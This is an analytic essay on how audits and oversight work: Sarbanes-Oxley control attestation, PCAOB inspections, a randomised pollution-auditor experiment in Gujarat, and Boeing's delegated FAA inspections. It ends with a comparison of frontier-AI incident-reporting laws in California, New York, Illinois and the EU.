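| Management reported ineffective controls, yearly average | 5.2% | 15.7% | 41.8% |
| Ineffective controls in all four years | 0.4% | 4.2% | 24.9% |
| Later restated the year's accounts | 1.6% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

The exempt companies reported ineffective controls far more often, but they are also much smaller. A company with three accountants may struggle to have one person check another's work, whether or not an outside auditor tests its controls. The companies with attestation may also have had more weaknesses than they reported, and repaired some before the end of the year because an auditor was going to test their controls.

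The restatement rates differ much less, but the exempt group includes many companies with little or no revenue, such as young biotechnology firms, whose accounts are simple and so have fewer errors to correct. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that attestation achieves little.

Changing the boundary between the groups can change these rates even if no company's controls improve. In 2020 the SEC moved many low-revenue companies into the exempt group. The share of middle-group companies reporting ineffective controls then fell from 12.8 to 9.1 percent, partly because of this change, according to Audit Analytics' *Major Improvements Seen in ICFR Due to Filer Status Change*.

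Comparing companies just above and just below a threshold would reduce the difference in size, but companies can influence which side they are on. Several studies cited by the SEC found unusually many companies just below the $75 million line in the years after 2002, although one found that the excess had almost disappeared after 2010. A company that keeps its float low to avoid attestation may be trying to hide problems or just to save the fee.

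### What attestation costs and what it may prevent

Estimates of the cost of attestation vary, partly because companies don't publish the fee separately. In 2019 the SEC put the total cost at $210,000 per company per year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, later studied 98 companies that had lost their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year they lost it, although attestation probably caused only part of the increase. An older survey of listed companies found an average total cost of $759,000 in the first year, including consultants and the companies' own staff.

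*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates what small companies gained and lost from the exemption between 2007 and 2014. The exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees, but some reported that their controls were effective when they were weak. These companies failed to fix the weaknesses, which reduced their operating performance by a total of $719 million. Their inaccurate reports also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value.

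The last two figures can't simply be added, because investors who bought shares before the delayed fall lost money but those who sold to them gained, and the fall may partly reflect the same poor performance that makes up the $719 million. That $719 million alone is nearly twice the saving in audit fees, but the saving leaves out consultants and staff time. If these would have cost about 85 percent as much as the extra audit fees, the exemption would have saved as much as it lost in performance. The survey figure of $759,000 suggests that such costs can be large, though the survey covered companies generally and included one-time expenses.

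Shareholders of every exempt company benefit from the lower fees, but only shareholders of the companies that misreported bear the losses. An investor with shares in hundreds of small companies might reasonably accept the exemption, while someone whose savings are mostly in one of them has more reason to want the attestation.

*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* (McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and colleagues, 2024) studied the 2020 change and found no such harm. It compared how reporting changed at newly exempt companies with how it changed at companies that still needed attestation, so constant differences between the groups, such as size, matter less than in the table. It found no significant difference in the weaknesses that managements disclosed or in the quality of the accounts.

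This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it comes from a working paper on companies with less than $100 million in revenue, many of which have simple accounts. The harm might also take years to appear, because auditors tested newly exempt companies' controls recently. Auditors now give more attention to controls in ordinary audits than they did when section 404 was new, which could explain why dropping the attestation mattered less after 2020 than Ge and colleagues' estimates would suggest.

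Exempt companies can buy an attestation voluntarily, but fewer than 6 percent did so in 2024. Most of them evidently think it isn't worth the money. But their managers have no reason to count the benefit to investors in other companies, who become more confident in the market, and managers who suspect that their controls are weak have a reason not to buy one. The GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) recommended that the SEC consider making companies disclose whether they had an attestation. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) requires companies to disclose this with a check box on the cover of the annual report.

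### The proposal to exempt more companies

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require attestation only from companies with a float of at least $2 billion that have been reporting for at least five years. This would exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60 percent of those that now need an attestation. The companies still covered would account for about 93.5 percent of the total market float.

Supporters say attestation costs divert money from investment, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. Some commenters sent the SEC evidence that earlier exemptions had led low-revenue companies to invest more without any detectable harm to their reporting, but the researchers who produced this evidence warned against extending the finding. The law professor Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but opposes the plan, arguing that it would turn a temporary exemption Congress designed for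 new companies into the permanent default.

Most of the evidence comes from companies much smaller than the ones the proposal would affect. Of the 1,596 companies, 964 are now in the SEC's largest category. The SEC expects attestation to reveal fewer weaknesses at such companies, because they are well established and more analysts follow them. This may be right, but Rice and Weber found that larger companies were less likely to report the weaknesses they had. A low rate of reported weaknesses among large companies is therefore poor evidence that they do not need an auditor's attestation.

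The SEC had not adopted the proposal by mid-October 2026. Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework* suggests that the SEC could do so as early as the first half of 2027.

### Who audits the auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body under the SEC's supervision, to inspect audit firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check in the working papers whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinions. This is a form of back-check, although the inspectors mostly review the auditor's work rather than repeat the whole audit.

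In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that in 39 percent of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or the controls. The rate was 46 percent in 2023. For the four largest firms, it fell from 26 to 20 percent. A client's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. Inspectors choose most audits for their risk and only some at random, so the rates can't be applied to audits in general, and a change from one year to the next may partly reflect a change in which audits they chose.

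Inspections of this kind depend on firms not knowing far in advance which audits inspectors will choose. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential PCAOB information about planned inspections and used it to improve the working papers for those audits beforehand. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in internal training exams. Had this gone undetected, the firm's inspection results would have looked better without any improvement in its other audits.

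In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the SEC, but the provision did not pass the Senate. The PCAOB's chair resigned that July. If the SEC's proposal takes effect, PCAOB inspectors will have fewer attestations to check, but they can still inspect the exempt companies' ordinary audits.

### Complaints from employees

The software company's junior accountants probably knew long before the testers did that nobody was reviewing contracts. Section 301 of the Act gives such employees a way to report problems without going through their managers. It requires a listed company's audit committee to have procedures for handling complaints about accounting, controls and auditing, and for letting employees raise concerns confidentially and anonymously.

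*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined more than a million internal reports from a large provider of complaint systems and found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. A high number of reports therefore seems to mean that employees trust the system enough to use it more often than it means that the company has many problems. In terms of the formula, differences between companies in the number of reports probably come more from the share of problems that employees bring forward than from the number of problems.

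The study can't show that encouraging complaints would reduce a company's fines. Well-run companies may both listen to employees and obey the law, and many of the reports had nothing to do with accounting. But the result is a good reason not to reward managers for keeping complaints low. The easiest way to do that is to make employees afraid to complain, which would deprive the audit committee of a source of information that doesn't depend on management's own tests.

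## Factories in Gujarat: changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, just as listed companies in the United States choose and pay the auditors who test their financial controls. In 2009, the state's regulator let four economists change this arrangement for about half the eligible plants in two regions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants were assigned to the new rules at random, so the results are much stronger evidence of cause than the comparisons available for American banks, factories and listed companies.

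### The market for a clean report

The High Court of Gujarat introduced the audits in 1996 because inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their findings to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB).

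The rules were strict on paper. An audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to get a new certificate from GPCB every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. GPCB could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and a plant that filed no report risked closure.

Even so, nobody had much faith in the reports. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Plants that reported paying for their audits paid about 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors could not have taken all the required samples. GPCB thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry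 then sued to have the audit requirement abolished, arguing that GPCB ignored the reports, but the court ruled against it.

This is roughly what one would expect when a plant can choose its own auditor. Auditors known for leniency attract clients, and an auditor who has agreed on the result beforehand has no reason to spend money on laboratory tests.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the two largest cities in Gujarat. The researchers placed 233 plants under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

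Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees whatever the report contained. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically 10 days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was, but the visits were unannounced.

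The fourth change, made in the second year, tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings vary. If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 240 and the standard deviation was 200, the score was −0.5. The researchers averaged these scores across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

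Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants that were still under the old rules. The researchers did not warn these plants' auditors or give GPCB the results. Between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at 408 plants from both groups.

### Too many readings just below the limit

The limit for suspended particles, which are dangerous to breathe, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported readings between 75 and 100 percent of that limit for 73 percent of plants.

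Honest readings could also have clustered this way if plants had spent just enough on filters to comply, or if the authorities had set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the back-checks should have clustered in the same range. Only 19 percent of them fell in it, and 59 percent were above the limit, compared with 7 percent of the auditors' readings.

The back-checks also found more plants far below the limit than the auditors had reported. An auditor covering up for a client has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so some auditors probably never measured anything and wrote down a number that looked safe.

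Plants knew in advance when the auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. This might explain part of the gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks, but not why auditors reported fewer very clean plants. Plants under the new rules had, if anything, more reason to prepare for the visit, which would make the new rules look less effective than they were.

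The table compares the two groups near the end of the second year. The first three rows cover all the main air and water pollutants.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
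| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new rules therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. By the same figures, auditors under the old rules reported about 35 readings above the limit for every 100 that the back-checks found, and auditors under the new rules reported about 86. The rate under the old rules is close to the 32 percent that Rice and Weber found for control weaknesses at listed companies.

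About 30 percent of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the plants that did file may have differed from the rest. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to make the filers resemble the whole sample, the fall in false reports of compliance was 19 percentage points instead of 23, which is still large.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Because better auditors might have signed up for the new scheme, the researchers compared each firm with itself. They found that auditors reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. The firms evidently knew how to do an honest audit and did so more often when the rules gave them a reason to.

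### Which of the changes mattered

Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Auditors who received a higher fee but faced no back-checks could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. With back-checks alone, plants would still choose their auditors, so a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win work. Randomly assigned auditors could not do the job properly if their fee didn't cover the laboratory tests.

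The higher fee alone seems not to have been enough to motivate proper audits. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements, while average pay rose by only about 21,000. An auditor who switched to doing it properly would typically have earned slightly less than before, unless honesty also protected future income.

There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. It did not jump at the other plants. However, this comparison was not randomised, and the bonuses were not the only change. The researchers had explained the bonus formula by applying it to each auditor's first-year readings, so some auditors may have become more careful because they now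 knew that someone could measure their errors.

The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check. They may have realised that these plants were no longer exempt from checking. At plants under the new rules, where auditors had expected back-checks for nearly two years, a recent one made no difference.

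The experiment does not isolate the effect of random assignment. *What Does Reputation Buy?*, a companion paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), reports that a few auditors did good work even under the old system, when plants chose their auditors, and that their clients incurred fewer costly penalties from GPCB. The paper suggests that these auditors may have used their reputations to shield selected clients from scrutiny. Such a market can therefore support some honest auditors, but there were evidently too few to make the reports reliable.

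### What the plants did about it

More accurate audits matter mainly if they lead to less pollution. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall difference depends partly on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers thought those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

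Yet the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, many of which apparently started far above the limit and remained above it.

GPCB's penalties are a good explanation. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10 percent of the actions it took were severe, meaning a closure warning or an order to cut off the plant's electricity. The rest were letters and citations. For readings more than 10 times the limit, over 70 percent of the actions were severe.

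Suppose a severe action costs a plant 5 million rupees, a water treatment system costs 1 million, and GPCB takes one action on every violation it learns of. If its auditor is honest, a plant slightly over the limit expects to lose less than 500,000 rupees, so it does better to keep polluting. A plant at more than 10 times the limit expects to lose over 3.5 million, so an honest audit leads it to buy the system.

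The worst polluters could also avoid an audit by not filing a report, usually claiming that they were ineligible. When the researchers looked only at plants that filed reports, the effect on emissions was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They suspect that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were not filing. A regulator that improves its audits therefore also needs to pursue plants that don't file.

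Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They describe these figures as far from definitive. The estimate of pollution damage may not suit local conditions, and the costs leave out some of what plants spent to reduce pollution.

### Doubling the number of inspections

The same four economists simultaneously ran a second experiment with GPCB, on its own inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and required the extra inspections to be assigned at random. Compliance at these plants increased only slightly.

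The extra inspections achieved little, even though GPCB did punish plants. In the year before the audit experiment, about one in ten of the plants that later filed audits had its utilities cut off at least once. In describing the study's *Replication Data*, the researchers attribute the weak effect to poor targeting, not to a lack of sanctions. An inspector who arrives at a randomly chosen plant will often find it within the limit or moderately above it, and GPCB rarely took severe action in such cases.

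Neither experiment shows what better information would do under a regulator that almost never punishes. The closest evidence comes from the moderate violators in the audit experiment. Their auditors became far more truthful, but their risk of a severe penalty stayed low and their emissions apparently changed little. More accurate reports would probably affect emissions even less where nobody faces a serious penalty.

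But the two experiments suggest that information is most useful when it helps a regulator find the worst offenders. Duflo and colleagues judged that GPCB knew little about plants' emissions and that better monitoring would reduce pollution. Reliable audits would give GPCB readings from every plant that filed, so it could send inspectors to the plants with the highest readings.

### From experiment to rule, and to other fields

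GPCB's leadership approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. The revised scheme assigns auditors at random, pays them a predetermined fee and has academic experts recheck their work. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the changes as part of what the experiment tested. 3ie does not list accuracy pay among the changes, although it is one of the few parts of the experiment with separate evidence of an effect. Duflo and colleagues observed the tested package for only two years, and they warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

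Pollution is unusually easy to back-check. A second team can take a sample from the same outlet a few days later, test it by the same standard method and compare the two numbers. Judgments, such as whether a weakness in financial controls is material, can't be tested this way. Two honest auditors may disagree, and a bonus for matching the back-checker would reward auditors for guessing the back-checker's opinion. Frequent random assignment also costs more when an auditor needs months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits.

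The Gujarat auditors were also outsiders with many potential clients. A company's own audit staff have one employer, so a regulator can't assign them at random or easily pay them from a common fund. Someone independent could still back-check their work, but the experiment offers only limited support for relying on back-checks alone, because the auditors it checked could lose future assignments or their certificates and were no longer paid by the companies they audited.

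## Boeing: safety inspection by the manufacturer's own staff

Many of the people who check whether Boeing's airplanes meet federal safety rules are Boeing employees, unlike the outside auditors in Gujarat. They work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, but Boeing pays them. Several of them knew about dangers in the 737 MAX before two of these airplanes crashed, but congressional investigators found no evidence that they told the FAA.

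### How the FAA delegates its work

A new airplane needs FAA approval at several stages. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the rules, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished airplane matches the design and is safe to fly. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a unit of its own employees do much of the checking for these approvals. The unit has more than 1,000 members, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the 2024 report of an expert panel that Congress ordered after the crashes.

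Suppose Boeing's engineers design a new cabin door and test it. A member of the unit must then decide, independently of Boeing, whether the tests show that the door meets the rules. But Boeing recruits, trains and pays the member, who may also do ordinary engineering work for the company. The FAA supervises and audits the unit.

The FAA delegates some inspection work to Boeing's own staff because it has few staff itself. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), the agency intended the Boeing unit to handle well-understood, low-risk designs so that FAA engineers could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety. This works only if someone correctly separates risky designs from routine ones, and Boeing had a financial reason to make one risky system look routine.

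### What Boeing's representatives knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the airplane's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one false reading could activate it. Two of the airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

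Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months. As one party's staff, they may have judged Boeing and the FAA more harshly than a neutral investigator would, but much of their evidence about who knew what comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes. The table lists what members of the unit knew, according to their report.

| Year | What at least one member knew | What the member did |
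|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | Four members knew at some point, and investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system | Agreed to the plan, apparently without telling the FAA |
| 2016 | MCAS might activate repeatedly or act on false sensor data | Raised the concern inside Boeing, but not with the FAA |
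| 2017–18 | Boeing was delivering airplanes on which a warning about conflicting sensor readings did not work | Did not tell the FAA |

Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds, so the simulator result should have been alarming. The plan from the 2013 meeting affected how closely the FAA would examine MCAS. According to the minutes, calling MCAS a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact", which would have cost Boeing money.

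In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the airplane at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash. Investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

Boeing found these problems, so d was high in the formula R = N × d × r + F, but r was close to zero. More thorough checking by the unit would have made little difference unless its members also passed on what they learned. The committee concluded that members broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent, because they had no general duty to tell the FAA about safety concerns. By comparison, a smartwatch manufacturer has a stricter duty to report suspected defects to its regulator.

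The committee was looking for failures, so its findings cannot show how often members of the unit stopped a bad design or alerted the FAA in time.

### A door plug without bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet over Oregon. The airplane landed safely with 177 people on board, eight of whom had minor injuries, according to CBS News. The four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing.

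The fuselage had arrived at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, with badly installed rivets, and workers had to remove the door plug to repair them (AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*). They opened it on September 18, 2023, according to Avgeekery, an aviation enthusiasts' site. Somebody later put it back without its four bolts, any one of which could have prevented the accident. Boeing had no record of who did the work, and investigators still didn't know 17 months after the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025).

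Boeing's procedures required workers who removed a part to document the removal, so that the company could make sure it was reinstalled. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* attributes the accident to Boeing's failure to give its workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow this procedure consistently.

The FAA already knew that Boeing had trouble with these records. The agency had been ineffective in making Boeing address "repetitive and systemic" failures in the removal process, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025).

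Unlike with MCAS, apparently no one whose job was to check the airplane knew about the missing bolts. With a removal record, a later inspector would have known to look for them. A duty to pass safety concerns to the FAA would have achieved little, because Boeing had lost the information at the second of the five steps, when a firm records what it finds.

The accident is also weak evidence against delegating the final inspection. After the MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for these airplanes and had its own inspectors certify each new one, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. The FAA itself had therefore certified the airplane with the missing bolts before it left Boeing. At the final inspection, an inspector sees a finished airplane and depends heavily on the factory's records of earlier work.

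### Pressure on the people who sign

In November 2016, while the FAA was considering whether to certify the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its inspection unit. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the results from a whistleblower. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show whether anyone approved something unsafe because of this pressure, but an inspector who is afraid to report pressure is probably also reluctant to cause an expensive delay.

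In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on members of the unit, according to Claims Journal (2020). By the time the FAA's expert panel began its work in 2023, Boeing had moved the unit's management away from the design engineers and business divisions. The panel interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA and analysed seven surveys. It found that the change had reduced opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in decisions about salaries and whom to furlough first.

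Some engineers in the unit had hardly met their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing also audited the work each engineer did for the FAA once a year, and the engineer's company supervisor took part. If an engineer refuses to approve a test report and delays a delivery by a week, the supervisor whose project is now late may help judge the engineer's work and then set the engineer's pay, which can influence the engineer even without a threat.

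Many other employees did not trust the promised anonymity of Speak Up, Boeing's online reporting portal launched in 2019, and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded or resolved concerns raised with managers. Some managers who decided on pay and discipline could also be asked to investigate safety reports from their own staff.

These findings come mostly from interviews, so they do not show how common retaliation was. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms to the unit were working, but the company provided none.

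FAA staff reported similar worries. In a February 2020 draft survey of the agency's aviation safety employees, 34 percent gave fear of retribution as a reason that colleagues didn't report safety issues, and 49 percent believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. The expert panel heard of cases in which FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overturned decisions by both the unit and the FAA team overseeing it, without consulting either. Having the government employ the inspectors instead of Boeing would therefore not guarantee their independence.

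### Reporting lines and safety management

Boeing placed the unit under a new chief aerospace safety officer and in 2022 appointed an ombudsperson to advise the unit's members. The FAA's rules already required the company to protect them from interference. Some proposals for safety auditors at AI developers include similar reporting lines.

The unit's new position matters most if it changes who decides on pay and promotion. The FAA's expert panel recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider excluding company supervisors from the annual audits of the unit's engineers. It also called for a process for investigating reports that was independent enough for employees to trust. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

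Another reform concerns safety management systems, which are routine procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. In 2009 Boeing told the FAA that it expected only small benefits from formally adopting one. In a 2015 settlement it promised to introduce one, and the FAA accepted its voluntary system in 2020. Congress ordered the FAA that year to require such systems at large manufacturers, and the agency proposed a rule in January 2023.

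An accepted system does not always prevent serious mistakes. Boeing had had one for nearly three years when its workers left the bolts out of the door plug. The expert panel found that the company's documents met the formal requirements, but many employees didn't know what the system was for or what part they played in it. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. An authority that only checks whether a system exists could easily miss these problems.

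Boeing's pay formula also gave executives limited reason to care about the result. Product safety determined about 4 percent of their annual bonus for 2022, although a separate long-term scheme required them to complete safety training.

### Fines and the loss of delegated powers

The 2015 settlement resolved two FAA enforcement cases and 11 other investigations. Boeing paid $12 million and risked paying up to $24 million more over five years if it did not improve. The two most senior people in its unit also had to stop advocating for the company. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a 2019 *Washington Post* report that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not used the provisions for further penalties.

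Even the full $36 million would have been less than 0.05 percent of the more than $80 billion in gross profit that Boeing earned between 2010 and 2015. By September 2025 the FAA had proposed another fine, of $3.14 million, over alleged problems in 737 production, according to Particle.news' *FAA Partially Restores Boeing’s Certification Role for 737 MAX and 787*.

Taking away Boeing's power to issue certificates may have put more pressure on the company, because it cannot deliver an airplane that is waiting for an FAA inspector. The FAA withdrew this power for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. Officials tried to restore it in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and based the 787 decision on only three inspections.

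The next attempt was more careful. Starting on September 29, 2025, Boeing's unit and the FAA took alternate weeks issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 airplanes (FAA 2025). The FAA (2026) reported that the two produced "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, and that Boeing regained the power to issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 airplanes on July 20, 2026.

This comparison is useful because airplanes from the same factories should have similar faults in either week, so Boeing's inspectors should have found fewer faults if they had been much more lenient than the FAA's. The comparison is less reliable than the back-checks in Gujarat, because the two groups examined different airplanes and Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare their results. The announcement also gives no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the results could have differed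 and still been called comparable.

The comparison is also likely to miss rare faults. Suppose each side certified 200 airplanes, and one airplane in 1,000 has a fault as serious as the missing bolts. The chance that none of the 400 airplanes has such a fault is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67 percent. In that case, the results would look reassuring even if neither side could have found such a fault. The FAA says it will continue to inspect the production line, where someone could have seen the missing bolts.

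### The case for keeping delegation

According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. The agency would need many more people to do the unit's work, and it would probably have to recruit some of them from Boeing. Those recruits would also gradually lose touch with how Boeing designs its airplanes. The MAX case partly supports this argument, since a member of the unit recognised the danger of false sensor data more than two years before the first crash.

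Aviation regulators around the world delegate work to manufacturers, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Flying became much safer in the last two decades of that period, as even the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledged. Delegation evidently didn't prevent this improvement, but airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers also contributed to it. We therefore can't tell from the overall record whether delegation made flying safer, or how much pressure on inspectors the system can tolerate.

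The better argument for delegation is that the unit's staff know things the FAA would struggle to find out. But that knowledge protects passengers only if it reaches someone willing to act on it. Requiring staff to tell the FAA about serious safety concerns, and protecting those who do, would keep the benefit of their expertise and address the main failure in the MAX case. The FAA would still need enough engineers of its own to understand the warnings, and the expert panel heard that experienced staff were leaving both the agency and Boeing.

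### Protecting employees who report mistakes

An Aviation Safety Action Program lets employees report safety problems, including their own errors, confidentially and without punishment. According to the FAA's expert panel, Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA have an agreement to run one in Washington state. Boeing runs its Speak Up program alone.

A mechanic might realise after a shift that nobody recorded the removal of a door plug. If admitting this could get the mechanic fired, staying quiet is tempting, especially since the bolts may well be in place. Protection from punishment makes it much easier to report the omission before the airplane leaves the factory. This protection resembles penalty relief for firms that disclose violations, but it applies to the person who knows about the mistake.

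The panel reported that protected reporting systems had provided useful information at other companies and recommended them for all Boeing sites, but it gave no figures on accidents prevented or faults found. The study of internal complaints at American companies offers some indirect support, but it did not compare protected reporting with ordinary complaint systems.

Protection also does not guarantee that people will come forward. The panel recorded the agreement as in place by early 2024 in Washington, the state where Renton is located. More than a year later, investigators still could not identify who had reinstalled the plug.

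## What the law requires AI developers to examine and report

In some cases, members of Boeing's inspection unit kept a safety concern from the FAA without breaking any rule. The companies that train the most capable AI models have less freedom to stay silent, because California and the European Union already require them to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. But the three state laws do little to make developers look for incidents, beyond holding them to their own promises.

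### Three state laws and a European code

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reached its final form in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)), and the governor signed it in July. Illinois borrowed many of the core duties from the other two states (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate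 Frontier AI* (2026)).

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold a tenth as high, at 10²⁵ operations of computing power, for models deployed in the EU. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Meta declined to sign and has to show that it complies in some other way.

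| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |
| What a large developer must examine | What its own published framework promises | The same, in a more detailed framework | The same as California | Risks from its models, and serious incidents |
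| What it must report | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The same | The same | Serious incidents |
| Deadline for an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services | Attorney general; emergency management agency; yearly outside auditor | European AI Office; outside evaluators for most new models |
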